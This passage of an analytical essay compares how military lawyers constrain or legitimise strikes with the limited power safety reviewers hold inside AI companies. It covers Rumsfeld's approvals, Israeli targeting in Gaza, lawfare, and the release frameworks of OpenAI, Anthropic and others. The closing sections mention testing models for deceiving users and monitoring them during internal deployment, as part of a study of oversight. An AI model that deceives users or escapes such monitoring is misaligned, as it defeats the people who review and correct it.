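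Even so, Dill's result counts against measuring constraint by the number of lawyers involved. Dill also observes that American air wars attracted more public condemnation as they became more legalised. She argues that this is because people expect killing in war to depend on what each victim has done, a standard that no army at war can meet and that the law does not impose.

### The strikes that went to Rumsfeld

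The invasion of Iraq also produced one of the few public figures on how often superiors approved the strikes expected to kill the most civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the cut-off of 30 expected civilian deaths, and that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had approved them all. The report, which the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq (CASI) reposted, drew on internal briefings and an interview with General Moseley, who ran the air war.

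Human Rights Watch also reported a threshold of 30. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reproduces a question to the Pentagon in which Senator John Kerry gave the threshold as 50 deaths. But Kerry cited the same newspaper report, so he probably confused the number of strikes with the number of people.

There were more than 50 of these strikes, about a quarter of one per cent of the campaign's roughly 20,000. Each was expected to kill more than 30 civilians, so Rumsfeld accepted a forecast of over 1,500 civilian deaths from these strikes alone. The actual number killed could have been higher or lower than forecast.

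Rumsfeld refused none of the strikes referred to him, but there could still have been a good deal of constraint earlier in the planning. Before the war, Pentagon officials described a target list that planners had "honed and vetted" for 12 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Killings Would Be Minimal, Defense Officials Say*. Planners who did not want to trouble the defence secretary had good reason to change the bomb or the hour until the estimate of civilian deaths fell below the threshold. If they did, the strikes that reached Rumsfeld were the ones that nobody could make less deadly and that commanders wanted anyway. Because Rumsfeld was a politician and not a lawyer, his approvals are also weak evidence of what legal advice had been given.

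The government described the campaign as exceptionally careful. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the war could kill fewer civilians than the Gulf War of 1991, in which an estimated 3,500 had died. *SECDEF* (Lopez, 2003), an Air Force news report from the first week of the war, quotes Rumsfeld assuring Iraqi civilians that "coalition air strikes are not aimed at you". His statement answers the charge of deliberately attacking civilians, but it does not address whether the expected harm in the 50 strikes was excessive, which is the question a lawyer would have had to consider.

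Commanders also had their own reasons to be careful. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Search of Lawful Targets* (2003), published a month before the invasion, reported that senior air planners cared greatly about the law of war, largely because they wanted acceptance at home and unity among allies. Planners with those motives would have spared many civilians even without lawyers.

Careful review could not make up for wrong intelligence. In one of the first attacks of the 2003 Iraq war, American stealth fighters and cruise missiles hit Dora Farms, near Baghdad, because intelligence placed Saddam Hussein in a bunker there, but there was no bunker. Intelligence was also wrong in the later strike on the Razzo family in Mosul.

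### When lawyers objected outright

Military lawyers' quiet suggestions are hard to count, but their open objections sometimes become known. In Afghanistan, a military lawyer advised a commander not to strike a convoy. Nobody had positively identified the target, and children were present. The lawyer told Jones that this advice had been "crystal clear", but that the commander "wanted to strike the convoy". The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting.

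The lawyer's first point was that the attackers did not know whom they were attacking. That is about as firm a ground for objection as the law of war provides, and it did not depend on the open-ended judgements that make proportionality so difficult. The account is the lawyer's own, and the commander might remember the conversation differently. If it is accurate, the advice was clear but failed because the lawyer could only advise and the commander had already decided what he wanted. The lawyer whom an air force planner removed from the targeting cell in the Gulf War could no longer advise at all.

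The best-documented American dissent concerned prisoners rather than targets, but it is useful because the objectors were far more powerful. In February and March 2003, senior lawyers from three services wrote memoranda opposing harsh interrogation methods. They were Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler of the Marine Corps, Major General Thomas Romig of the Army and Major General Jack Rives of the Air Force. All three had high rank and time to write. Dickinson's source for the memoranda is a New York Times report from July 2005, more than two years after they were written.

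In September 2006, three and a half years after the memoranda, the Army adopted an interrogation manual that required compliance with the Geneva Conventions. Congress exempted CIA interrogators from the manual's rules unless they were working under the Defense Department's control or in one of its facilities. The armed forces therefore ended up with roughly the rules their lawyers had wanted. The memoranda were probably not the main reason, because photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison had caused a worldwide scandal in 2004. But when the argument became public, the memoranda were dated proof that military lawyers had objected at the time. By contrast, the warning about the Afghan convoy is known only because the lawyer later described it to a researcher.

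Dissent did not end every objector's career. Rives went on to become the Air Force's most senior lawyer.

### Replacing or moving the lawyers

A superior who dislikes legal advice can replace the lawyers who give it instead of overruling them. Hegseth fired the services' top lawyers in February 2025, calling them "roadblocks". He objected to their general attitude and did not identify any strike or order on which their advice had been wrong.

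A respectable argument supports Hegseth's side. Jones's interviews show that advisers with no formal power to decide can acquire a great deal of informal power, and an elected government may reasonably want to return that power to those who answer for the results. Israel's Winograd Commission had made a milder form of this complaint.

The dismissals are also some evidence against the view that military lawyers merely legitimise decisions, since a defence secretary has little reason to call people roadblocks if they never block anything. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an official may dismiss people to send a signal or because of what he expects them to do. The signal could matter more than the vacancies, because a mid-ranking lawyer who has watched three superiors lose their posts may soften the next objection. That change would leave as little trace as a lawyer's successful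 suggestion about a bomb.

Lawyers can also be taken off military work for reasons unrelated to their advice. In 2026 the American government was using military lawyers to fill civilian posts, though estimates of how many vary widely. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) put the number who had served as immigration judges and special assistant US attorneys at roughly 600. Earlier that June, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026) had referred to dozens.

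Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited the Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs. A bipartisan group then proposed that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, examine whether the practice was harming readiness and morale (Novelly, 2026, *Congress wants answers on Pentagon's use of military lawyers in civilian jobs*). A Senate measure would also require an investigation. By July the dispute also involved reservists. In *Why It's Wrong to Involuntarily Mobilize Reserve JAGs for Immigration Cases*, Turley and Ewers (2026) argued that federal law allows the government to call up reservists involuntarily only to provide forces for wars or national emergencies.

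This evidence shows how easily consultation can shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it, but not that any strike went ahead without a lawyer who would otherwise have reviewed it. Jones writes that "legal advice only matters if it is given or heard", and he found that lawyers were already often missing from the lower levels of command, where many urgent strikes begin.

### What separates the cases

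The most important difference seems to be how much the recipient must give up to follow the advice. Lawyers say they routinely obtain changes that let the commander keep the target, such as a smaller bomb or a night attack. In the Afghan case, the lawyer asked the commander to give up the strike and did not succeed. Rumsfeld's approvals fit the same pattern if, as seems likely, planners had already made the minor changes before a proposal reached him.

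Time helps a lawyer, because a planner can rework a strike that is still a week away. But the lawyers who wrote the interrogation memoranda had plenty of time and still did not win the argument in 2003. Clear rules also help only to a point. Dill's research suggests that vague rules let planners extend the list of targets with a good conscience, so a lawyer needs a fairly precise rule to object firmly. The convoy case suggests that even a precise rule is not much use if only the commander is in a position to enforce it.

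The remaining item on Dickinson's list is the separate hierarchy, which gives a lawyer someone to turn to other than the commander. It probably protects a captain or major who has to tell a colonel that a plan is unlawful. In 2003 it protected the service lawyers well enough for them to put their dissent in writing, and for one of them, Rives, to be promoted afterwards. But the hierarchy ends at the defence secretary, who removed its most senior lawyers in 2025.

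This evidence comes from a handful of cases, which are not a fair sample. The failures became known because civilians died or officials disagreed in public, but when a lawyer talks a commander out of a bad strike, there is usually nothing for outsiders to notice.

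## Does legal advice also make more force acceptable?

A military lawyer who persuades a commander to use a smaller bomb may reduce the harm from that strike. But the lawyer's approval may also make the commander more willing to order the next strike, and the public more willing to accept it. Several scholars argue that legal advice has helped armies use more force in this way, and critics make a similar argument about safety teams at AI companies. The scholars explain convincingly how this could happen, but they have much less evidence that legal advice makes wars more destructive overall.

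### How law could enable force

During the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition repeatedly cited international law to condemn Iraq and to praise its own restraint. *The Legitimation of Violence* (af Jochnick and Normand, 1994) objects that people take "legal war" to mean humane war, when it only means a war that "complies with a set of technical guidelines". It argues that states wrote those guidelines and deliberately put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values. The laws of war, it concludes, have "facilitated rather than restrained wartime violence", and may have increased the destruction in Iraq by making the bombing look just. The paper cites studies that put the civilian death toll at over 100,000, against a press estimate of 3,500. The higher figure presumably includes people who died later from the war's effects. The paper does not condemn the effort to humanise war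 through law, and suggests that states might still agree on limits that work.

David Kennedy, a professor at Harvard Law School, made a related argument in a 2006 lecture, published as *Modern War and Modern Law* (Kennedy, 2007). A soldier has a legal privilege to kill within the rules but commits a crime by killing outside them. So whoever drafts a narrow prohibition also legitimises whatever it leaves out. Military leaders tend to outlaw weapons they no longer need. A rule can also push troops towards a worse weapon. Police can lawfully use tear gas but soldiers in combat cannot, so soldiers clearing a cave might use a firebomb instead. Kennedy also thought that the abuse of prisoners was probably not the worst thing that happened in Iraq, although the law of war focused public outrage on it.

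Lieblich (2019) argues in *The Facilitative Function of Jus in Bello* that the law of war can facilitate war even if it consists of prohibitions and never requires anyone to attack. Lieblich says lawyers should look at how rules function as well as how they are worded. Military practice supports this to some extent, since commanders normally take "no legal objection" as permission.

Kennedy worried more about language. Officers, humanitarian groups and politicians now all argue about violence in terms such as "necessary" and "proportional". He thought this sometimes helps people discuss a war across cultures, but that more often all parties feel their cause is just, with "no one feeling responsible for the deaths and suffering of war".

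In *Legislative Attack*, Eyal Weizman (2010), an architect who studies the Israeli occupation, applied these ideas to the lawyers themselves. Israel's 22-day attack on Gaza in December 2008 and January 2009 killed about 1,300 people. It was one of the most destructive of Israel's recent wars on the Palestinians and the one in which its legal experts were most closely involved. Weizman argued that these two facts are connected. Military lawyers describe their work as finding the right balance between the need for an attack and the number of bystanders it will kill. Under this logic of the lesser evil, 12 deaths can look like an achievement because a cruder attack would have killed 250.

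Jones reached a similar conclusion from his interviews. In his dissertation, *The war lawyers*, he wrote that military lawyers use the law to reduce violence, but also to "enable, legitimise and sometimes even extend it". Gregory (2021), reviewing the book that followed, says Jones argues that Israel carried out its attacks on Gaza through law, rather than by suspending it as others had claimed, because in deciding what the army could not hit, the lawyers also established what it could. The book covers only attacks before its publication in 2020. In Jones's account, there are limits to what law can make look acceptable, and lawyers steer force towards some targets and away from others, but the total violence can still be terrible. Gregory quotes the journalist Anand Gopal, who wrote that American forces razed the Syrian city of Raqqa "without committing a single obvious war crime".

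These writers tend to treat four separate mechanisms as one. Legal approval can ease the decision-maker's conscience, persuade outsiders, turn a moral question into a technical one and, if armies repeat a practice often enough, change the rule itself.

### Easing the decision-maker's conscience

In the interview *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones, 2024), Jones describes asking ten American commanders who is responsible for a targeting operation. Eight said the lawyer, and two said the responsibility is shared. The lawyers named the commander. The sample is small, but the commanders' answers contradict the law on command. If both groups meant what they told Jones, a strike can go ahead without anyone feeling that they chose it.

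Daniel Reisner, who headed the Israeli army's international law division for ten years, told Jones about one such case from the early 2000s. Hamas was interrogating a man who had informed for Israel, and officers wanted to kill the interrogators before he gave anything away. The officers did not know who was in the buildings next door and could not decide, so they asked Reisner whether they could strike. He told them that the decision was theirs, but pointed out that no washing was hanging outside, which in summer suggested that nobody was home. This made the strike easier to order, and Jones understood it as a green light.

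In the best-known case, Israeli aircraft bombed a police graduation ceremony on 27 December 2008, the first day of the Gaza offensive, and killed dozens of policemen. Feldman and Blau (2009) reported in *Consent and advise*, a Haaretz investigation, that officers had argued about the plan for months. The difficulty was with deliberately killing the graduates, not with bombing the site. A source involved in the planning said that the graduates were "ostensibly civilians" at that moment, and spoke of "soul-searching".

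Military Intelligence was convinced the attack was justified and kept pressing for it. The army's lawyers objected at first, although *How IDF legal experts legitimized strikes involving Gaza civilians*, an earlier report by the same journalists, described them as undecided. The lawyers eventually approved the strike, reasoning that the police would fight if Israel invaded, though they had no information that any individual graduate would do so. Yuval Shany, a professor of international law at the Hebrew University, objected that the same argument would make Israeli reservists legitimate targets, or even 16-year-olds due for conscription in two years.

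This partly fits the critics' account, because officers had doubts, lawyers resolved them and the strike went ahead. But Military Intelligence had wanted the strike from the start, and without lawyers the strike would probably have met less resistance. The legal approval is more likely to have mattered for other targets, because its reasoning covered every police officer in Gaza. Geva's *Military Lawyers Making Law* reports that 24 of the about one hundred sites Israel struck on the first day were police stations, and that Israel had hit all sixty police stations in the territory by the end of the operation. A commander who simply overrode private doubts about one ceremony would not have produced such a broad rule.

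Legal approval does not ease everyone's conscience. Jones knows a military lawyer who tried to write about his moral responsibility for strikes he had advised on, and who suffers from something like post-traumatic stress, although legally he did nothing wrong.

### Persuading outsiders

During the same offensive, Israel publicised how closely its lawyers supervised the bombing. Jones first learned that military lawyers existed when he heard them defend the operation to English-speaking audiences. Tzipi Livni, a former foreign minister, later compared the army's legal protection to Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets.

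Many outsiders were not persuaded, and accusations of war crimes followed. In January 2010 the chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, ordered commanders to consult lawyers during battle as well as beforehand. Several commanders objected. JURIST's *Israel military chief orders legal consultations during future conflicts* (2010) reported that Israel wanted to avoid more such accusations. The army's need for legitimacy therefore gave its lawyers more access to commanders and more chances to change what commanders did.

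Israel's High Court has been more receptive to the military's lawyers. During the first Palestinian uprising, which began in 1987, the court reviewed many army policies and sided with the lawyers in the vast majority of cases. This resembles how American judges deferred to employers' complaint procedures. But the court's record alone cannot show whether the judges were deferring or the lawyers had already talked the army out of its worst policies.

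One policy from that period shows how lawyers can both constrain the use of force and legitimise it. The army wanted to use rubber-coated metal bullets against demonstrators and consulted its lawyers on the conditions for using them. The orders prohibited firing from closer than 70 metres, and the chief of staff stated that the bullets were not lethal beyond that distance. By March 1990, the bullets had killed 128 Palestinians, according to the army's figures. Geva accepts that soldiers might have had looser orders without the lawyers, but argues that the lawyers' involvement in the discussions led the authorities to see the shooting as legitimate.

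Arguing about legality can also crowd out other objections. Jones agrees with the historian Samuel Moyn that opponents of the Vietnam War rejected the war as a whole, whereas many later campaigners opposed particular weapons or the torture of prisoners. In May 2021 Israel bombed a Gaza tower that housed some sixty apartments and the offices of the Associated Press and Al Jazeera. The army's chief lawyer ruled the strike lawful. According to Haaretz, a few senior defence officials had warned of the damage to Israel's image, so not everyone inside the army assumed that a lawful strike would be acceptable.

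### Turning a moral question into a technical one

The writer Michael Ignatieff observed that lawyers give harried commanders legal cover by "turning complex issues of morality into technical issues of legality". A commander may still have private doubts, but knows that prosecution is unlikely.

In a 2002 exercise, an Israeli team that included Reisner and the philosopher Asa Kasher considered a Palestinian bachelor, aged between 18 and 45, who was certain to kill an Israeli man in the same age range the next day. A missile was certain to stop him. Each member wrote down how many other Palestinian bachelors of that age the missile could acceptably kill. The answers ranged from zero to as many as necessary, and the average was 3.14. Reisner's answer was two.

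The average only summarises a disagreement, though it looks like a finding. Kennedy fears that legal language encourages this kind of mistake by creating the illusion of an objective way to balance civilian lives against military goals, according to Harvard Law School's *Professor David Kennedy ’80*. But the exercise also made each member state a view on a question that officers can easily avoid. Reisner did not know the right number, but he concluded from the exercise that a commander should have to ask the question before an attack and give a reasonable answer.

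Warnings are a more consequential example because they can change how the army classifies the people in a building. In the 2008–09 offensive, the Israeli army telephoned residents before bombing their homes, and sometimes fired a harmless munition at the roof. It claimed to have made 250,000 calls, in a territory with about 200,000 homes. A warning can save the people who leave, but an officer in the international law division told Feldman and Blau that those who enter a house despite a warning are voluntary human shields, and that legally "I do not have to show consideration for them". Weizman concluded in *Lawfare in Gaza* that warnings could multiply destruction, because they let the army treat most buildings in Gaza as legitimate targets.

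The law allowed a different conclusion from the officer's. Reisner, who had by then retired from the army, held that a civilian on a roof was still a civilian and could not be a target, though the death might count as lawful collateral damage. On Reisner's reading, commanders still had to weigh the lives of people who stayed after a warning, so giving one would have left commanders much less free to bomb than on the officer's reading.

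### Changing the rule by breaking it

Some international law is customary, meaning it grows out of what states do and accept as lawful. A state that breaks a customary rule may therefore start a new one if enough others follow. Reisner told Feldman and Blau, "International law progresses through violations." He added that if ordinary law worked like this, the speed limit would be 115 kilometres an hour.

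His example was targeted killing, the planned killing of a particular person. Before the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000, Israel could deny such operations. That became harder after December 2000, when Israeli forces shot dead Thabet Thabet, a senior Fatah official in the West Bank, and critics called it the murder of a civilian. The army asked its lawyers for a legal justification.

Under human rights law, which governs policing, the state may kill a suspect only as a last resort. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without trying to arrest them first. Israel had treated the occupied territories mainly as a policing matter, so its lawyers devised a category between the two, "armed conflict short of war". Reisner told Jones that he made up the phrase one evening. Under this category, once terrorism passed a certain level of violence, the army could use force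 against militants as it would against an enemy army, subject to specific rules.

In April 2001 Reisner presented the idea to George Mitchell, the American envoy who led an international inquiry into the violence. Mitchell's committee rejected it and urged Israel to go back to law enforcement. Reisner said "it took four months and four planes" to change American opinion, referring to the attacks of 11 September. Jones argues that the United States and Britain later adopted the Israeli lawyers' constructs to justify their own targeted killings. By 2009 Reisner considered the practice central to what the world accepts.

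This is the best documented of the four mechanisms, with a known author, a rejection and later adopters. But Reisner attributes much of the change to the hijacked planes, and the United States might have reached a similar theory without Israel's help. Customary law also needs acceptance from more than two powerful allies, and Jones acknowledges that many European lawyers consider these interpretations illegitimate. By Reisner's account, Israel had previously killed people and denied it, so there would have been killings without the new legal category too. The category probably made killings easier to repeat, but it also gave critics a stated legal position to attack, which Israel's denials had not.

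### Two meanings of lawfare

A second group of critics thinks that military lawyers constrain armies far too much. Both groups use the word "lawfare", which Charles Dunlap, an American air force lawyer, brought into wide use. *Law and Military Interventions* (Dunlap, 2001) defined it as the use of law to achieve a military objective. The definition is neutral, and Dunlap noted that lawfare sometimes reduces suffering, but most of his examples involved weaker enemies engaged in a "cynical manipulation of the rule of law". The Taliban had reportedly parked a tank and two anti-aircraft guns under trees in front of an aid agency's office, so the Americans would have to spare the weapons or be seen bombing humanitarians.

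"Lawfare" was later often used as an accusation against people who bring legal complaints about Western armies. In the student thesis *Unconventional Lawfare*, Miller (2017) calls it a tactic terrorist groups use to make the United States look like the real terrorist. This criticism predates the word's popularity. Political scientist Richard Betts wrote of the 1999 Kosovo war that NATO's lawyers "became in effect, its tactical commanders". Weizman and Jones instead applied the word to states that use legal argument to expand what they may attack.

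Betts thinks that law constrains strong armies, while Jones thinks it serves them, but both think it has a real effect. They could both be right about different targets, since lawyers who stop a strike on a bridge may also approve one on a police station.

In February 1991 an American strike on a Baghdad bunker, mistaken for a command post, killed at least 408 civilians sheltering inside. Both sides have discussed the case. Dunlap maintains that the attack broke no law, but that pictures of the bodies led worried coalition leaders to put the city virtually off-limits to bombers. Jones stresses that the military said it had not known about the civilians and that no serious investigation followed. In both accounts, legal review did not prevent the strike, and fear of the public's reaction did more than law to prevent further ones. If legal approval makes the public less likely to react this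 way, it weakens a restraint that has sometimes worked better than legal review.

### Would there have been fewer strikes without lawyers?

It is as hard to show that legal advice leads to more force as to show that it leads to less. Researchers could ask commanders to record a decision before hearing from the lawyer, compare it with the final order, and count the strikes that lawyers encouraged as well as those they prevented. Armies are unlikely to allow this, and the legitimation literature rests mostly on interviews, documents and the timing of events.

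The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Geva, who interviewed 14 Israeli military legal officers in 2012 and 2013. One officer recalled commanders who thought the law forbade them to attack mosques. The officer corrected them: "You can attack, no problem." This advice removed a restraint the commanders would otherwise have observed, though it is one anecdote and Geva does not report whether an attack followed. The case is good evidence that a lawyer can free commanders who overestimate what the law forbids, but those commanders might never have hesitated if they had not cared about the law.

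Geva asked another senior officer whether legal practice reduced civilian deaths. The officer was not sure, and added that "the opposite is sometimes true". Geva treats such remarks as stories that lawyers tell about their work, not as facts, and the stories have changed. During the first uprising, the defence minister, Yitzhak Rabin, was widely quoted as telling commanders to break demonstrators' arms and legs. David Yahav, then head of the international law division, says he threatened to quit unless the chief of staff gave direct guidance to stop the beatings. The army's chief lawyer sent a memo demanding that they end, which led to confrontations with officers and politicians. Lawyers then saw themselves as an obstacle to violence. After 2000, when they sat with commanders regularly, they more often described their job as helping the army to win lawfully. Dickinson thought that working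 alongside troops helped lawyers to constrain them, but Geva's history suggests that it can also lead lawyers to adopt the commanders' view.

The correlation between legal involvement and destruction in war is weaker evidence. Weizman links the most lawyers with the most destruction, and *The Dismal History of the Laws of War* (2011) relays a similar remark about the twentieth century, that rules of war multiplied just as warfare became more destructive than ever. But an army that plans to bomb a crowded city and expects accusations has good reason to bring in more lawyers, so the destruction may explain the lawyers. Dunlap notes that civilians have made up a growing share of war deaths since the Geneva Conventions of 1949, and thinks this is probably because civil wars have spread.

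Some of the damage in Gaza also occurred where lawyers had little influence. The general in charge of the southern front left his legal adviser out of the situation appraisal before the offensive. Soldiers reported destroying whole streets, although the operation's legal annex required them to choose the less damaging option where it would meet the military need. JURIST reported that commanders rarely consulted lawyers once combat began. Feldman and Blau, by contrast, found that lawyers posted to the Gaza division took part in authorising targets that appeared during the fighting. Weizman concedes it is unclear whether field commanders would have approved so much destruction if they had felt more exposed to legal action.

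Defenders of legal advice point out that armies without lawyers, as in Vietnam, have not been gentler. Jones grants that armies now destroy whole cities less often than they did in the Second World War. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that removing the lawyers would by itself reduce the killing, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that each strike has become less deadly while governments find it easier to order many of them. As with the air wars that Dill compared, too much else changed over the same decades for the comparison to isolate the effect of lawyers.

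They also reply that people can reject a legal justification on legal grounds. Mitchell's committee did so in 2001, as did Shany after the police ceremony. Gabriella Blum, a former officer in the international law division who now teaches at Harvard, argues that cynical use of a legal distinction is no reason to scrap it. In the war that began in October 2023, Israeli officials again said that their operations were lawful. Janina Dill and the legal scholar Tom Dannenbaum rejected this and argued that other states should suspend arms sales, according to the University of Oxford's *New legal paper on Gaza urges immediate action*. Jones is sceptical, but he thinks that legal criticism would not upset armies so much if it had no effect.

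Refusal of this kind usually comes from outside, after the bombing, and rarely settles the matter. The Lieber Institute's *Inside IDF Targeting*, for instance, concluded in 2023 that Israel's positions on targeting law were "well within the mainstream". In Weizman's view, what matters is who has the power to make others accept their interpretation.

A lawyer inside the army can reject a proposal in time to stop it, but seems to do so rarely. When Feldman and Blau asked Reisner how often he had flatly opposed an army proposal, he recalled one case, in which he told a senior officer that going further would be illegal and would probably oblige Reisner to begin legal proceedings. The officer held back. One refusal in a long career suggests very little constraint, but Reisner also said that officers came to know the legal tests so well that the lawyers felt superfluous. The officers may have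 stopped proposing strikes that would fail the tests, or they may have learned how to describe a strike so that it would pass.

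## Who inside an AI lab can stop a model?

At most large AI companies, the chief executive or a few senior executives decide whether a model goes ahead, and safety staff advise them. Anthropic is a partial exception, because a designated safety official shares the decision. At OpenAI, the board can reverse the executives' decisions. Most written rules concern public release, although employees often use a model for months before customers can.

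### From training to release

Engineers first train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, to predict enormous amounts of text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers and actions that score well. Safety staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and for dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving its users. The company then deploys the model internally, and its own staff use it, often to write code or run experiments. Finally, the company may release it to customers.

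According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, the company uses different safeguards at each stage. It keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal deployment, and adds protection against misuse by outsiders at release.

The stages overlap in practice. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff several unfinished versions, and more of them used the model over time. Unlike a release, this kind of use has no obvious starting date on which a reviewer can object.

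Lawyers and policy staff seem to have most influence on the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, makes the legal department responsible for revising it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct role at Amazon, where testers must report any model that crosses a danger threshold to the executive in charge of the model team, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Policy staff also deal with governments. Anthropic, for example, plans to recommend ways for policymakers to detect new biological threats.

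### OpenAI's advisers and board

Decisions at OpenAI follow its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called its foundation when announcing the newer governance framework in May. Staff write one report on the model's capabilities, based on their test results, and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, then judges how dangerous the model's capabilities are and how much risk the safeguards would leave. It recommends what to do, and executives can accept or reject the recommendation.

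The advisory group (SAG) therefore has only a right to be consulted, and not on every decision. Stelling and colleagues quote a provision that "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". The group's members presumably also answer to the executives they advise, as some military lawyers answer only to their unit's commander.

The group may have more influence earlier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that it approves OpenAI's threat models, accounts of how a model could cause severe harm. OpenAI sets its danger thresholds to match them. If a model reaches the High threshold, the company must "sufficiently" reduce the risk before release. At the Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. A finding that a model has reached High can therefore delay its launch while engineers build protections, unless the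 executives reject the finding. Military lawyers have the same kind of early influence when they help write rules of engagement.

The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the executives' decisions and demand reports. The board has a veto, since it can reverse a decision or order a different course and the executives cannot override it. But directors are not embedded reviewers. They don't run the tests, and they depend heavily on reports from the executives whose decisions they might reverse.

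European law has added a second board. OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the European Union, has its own directors, and OpenAI's governance framework gives them oversight of the largest risks for EU purposes. OpenAI shows both this board and the Safety and Security Committee any important change to the framework. The framework does not specify whether the Irish board could stop the American company from releasing a model.

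OpenAI may also extend formal review to training. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI was still drafting a framework to make this standard practice. How much the framework constrains training will depend on who can reject a weak safety case and whether the run stops during their review.

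### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives an embedded reviewer more formal power. The company's experts assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

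The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models, reviews major contracts and checks whether safety work has enough resources. Because the officer and the chief executive decide together, the officer's refusal might work as a veto. But the policy's governance rules do not specify who prevails if they disagree, or who can dismiss the officer.

It is also unclear how independent the officer is meant to be. Risk managers in other industries often separate the people who make decisions and own the risks (the first line) from the people who advise and challenge them (the second line). Stelling and colleagues could not tell from an earlier version of the policy which line the officer belonged to, and the current version still gives the officer duties of both kinds. The officer approves models, interprets the rules for approving them and receives complaints that someone has broken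 those rules. Anthropic lessens this conflict by letting staff complain to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The chief executive and the officer then share the decision, the report and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. Normally these two bodies only receive the information, but both must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major part in the case for going ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create so much. Suppose Anthropic concluded that its new model could help terrorists, but that a rival's model already on sale could help them almost as much. The board or the Trust could then refuse approval, and the chief executive could not override them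 alone.

This veto could matter a great deal because it covers the argument from marginal risk, which is the one competition is most likely to encourage. Its reach depends on who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role" in a decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes approval as necessary when the decision rests partly on marginal risk. Under the July version, however, relying partly on marginal risk only obliges Anthropic to explain the comparison with its competitors, and approval is required only if marginal risk played a major role. The chief executive and the officer would probably be the first to judge whether it played that role in their own reasoning.

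The Trust can also require an outside review of any Risk Report, regardless of marginal risk, and Anthropic needs its approval when choosing the reviewers. The Trust has less control over the policy itself, because the chief executive and the officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

### Twelve companies' frameworks

The rules at the other large companies are less specific. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI compared safety frameworks from twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. They scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received nothing for a criterion it ignored, 50 per cent for moderate detail and 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm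 commitment. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked all the scores.

The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median for governance alone was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. The newness of AI therefore doesn't explain much of the shortfall, because some competitor had already written a better rule.

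Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. An internal auditor checks whether the tests and safeguards that managers describe exist and work, without needing the managers' permission. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25 per cent for having a board risk committee, and both scored 90 per cent. OpenAI's framework let directors reverse a decision but gave them no internal auditors to check the information behind it.

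Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent on governance. Its framework mentions "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review updates, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee. Meta refers to a leadership team and to advice from company leaders in several disciplines. It promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk, but a model meets that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Pistillo cites a newer Meta document, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, so Meta's scores may not reflect its current rules.

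Microsoft is clearer about who decides, because it gives designated senior executives authority over risks. It also scored highest on internal audit, at 50 per cent, although its auditors might only check whether staff followed the procedure. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 10 per cent for explaining how it decides whether to proceed and zero for structured risk reports to senior management or the board. It reserves the right to shut down a dangerous system temporarily but does not promise to.

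At all six companies, staff run most of the tests, and outsiders take part largely at the company's discretion. The scores also don't show a safety reviewer at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI who clearly answers to anyone but the executives responsible for the product, though Microsoft's internal auditors come closest.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Strongest power of an embedded reviewer |
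|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust, if marginal risk is a major argument | Possible veto |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Senior executives | Board | Consultation, with some power to delay |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Designated senior executives | Unclear | Consultation |
| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines | A leadership team | Unclear | Consultation |
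| Google DeepMind | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Consultation at most |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None identifiable |

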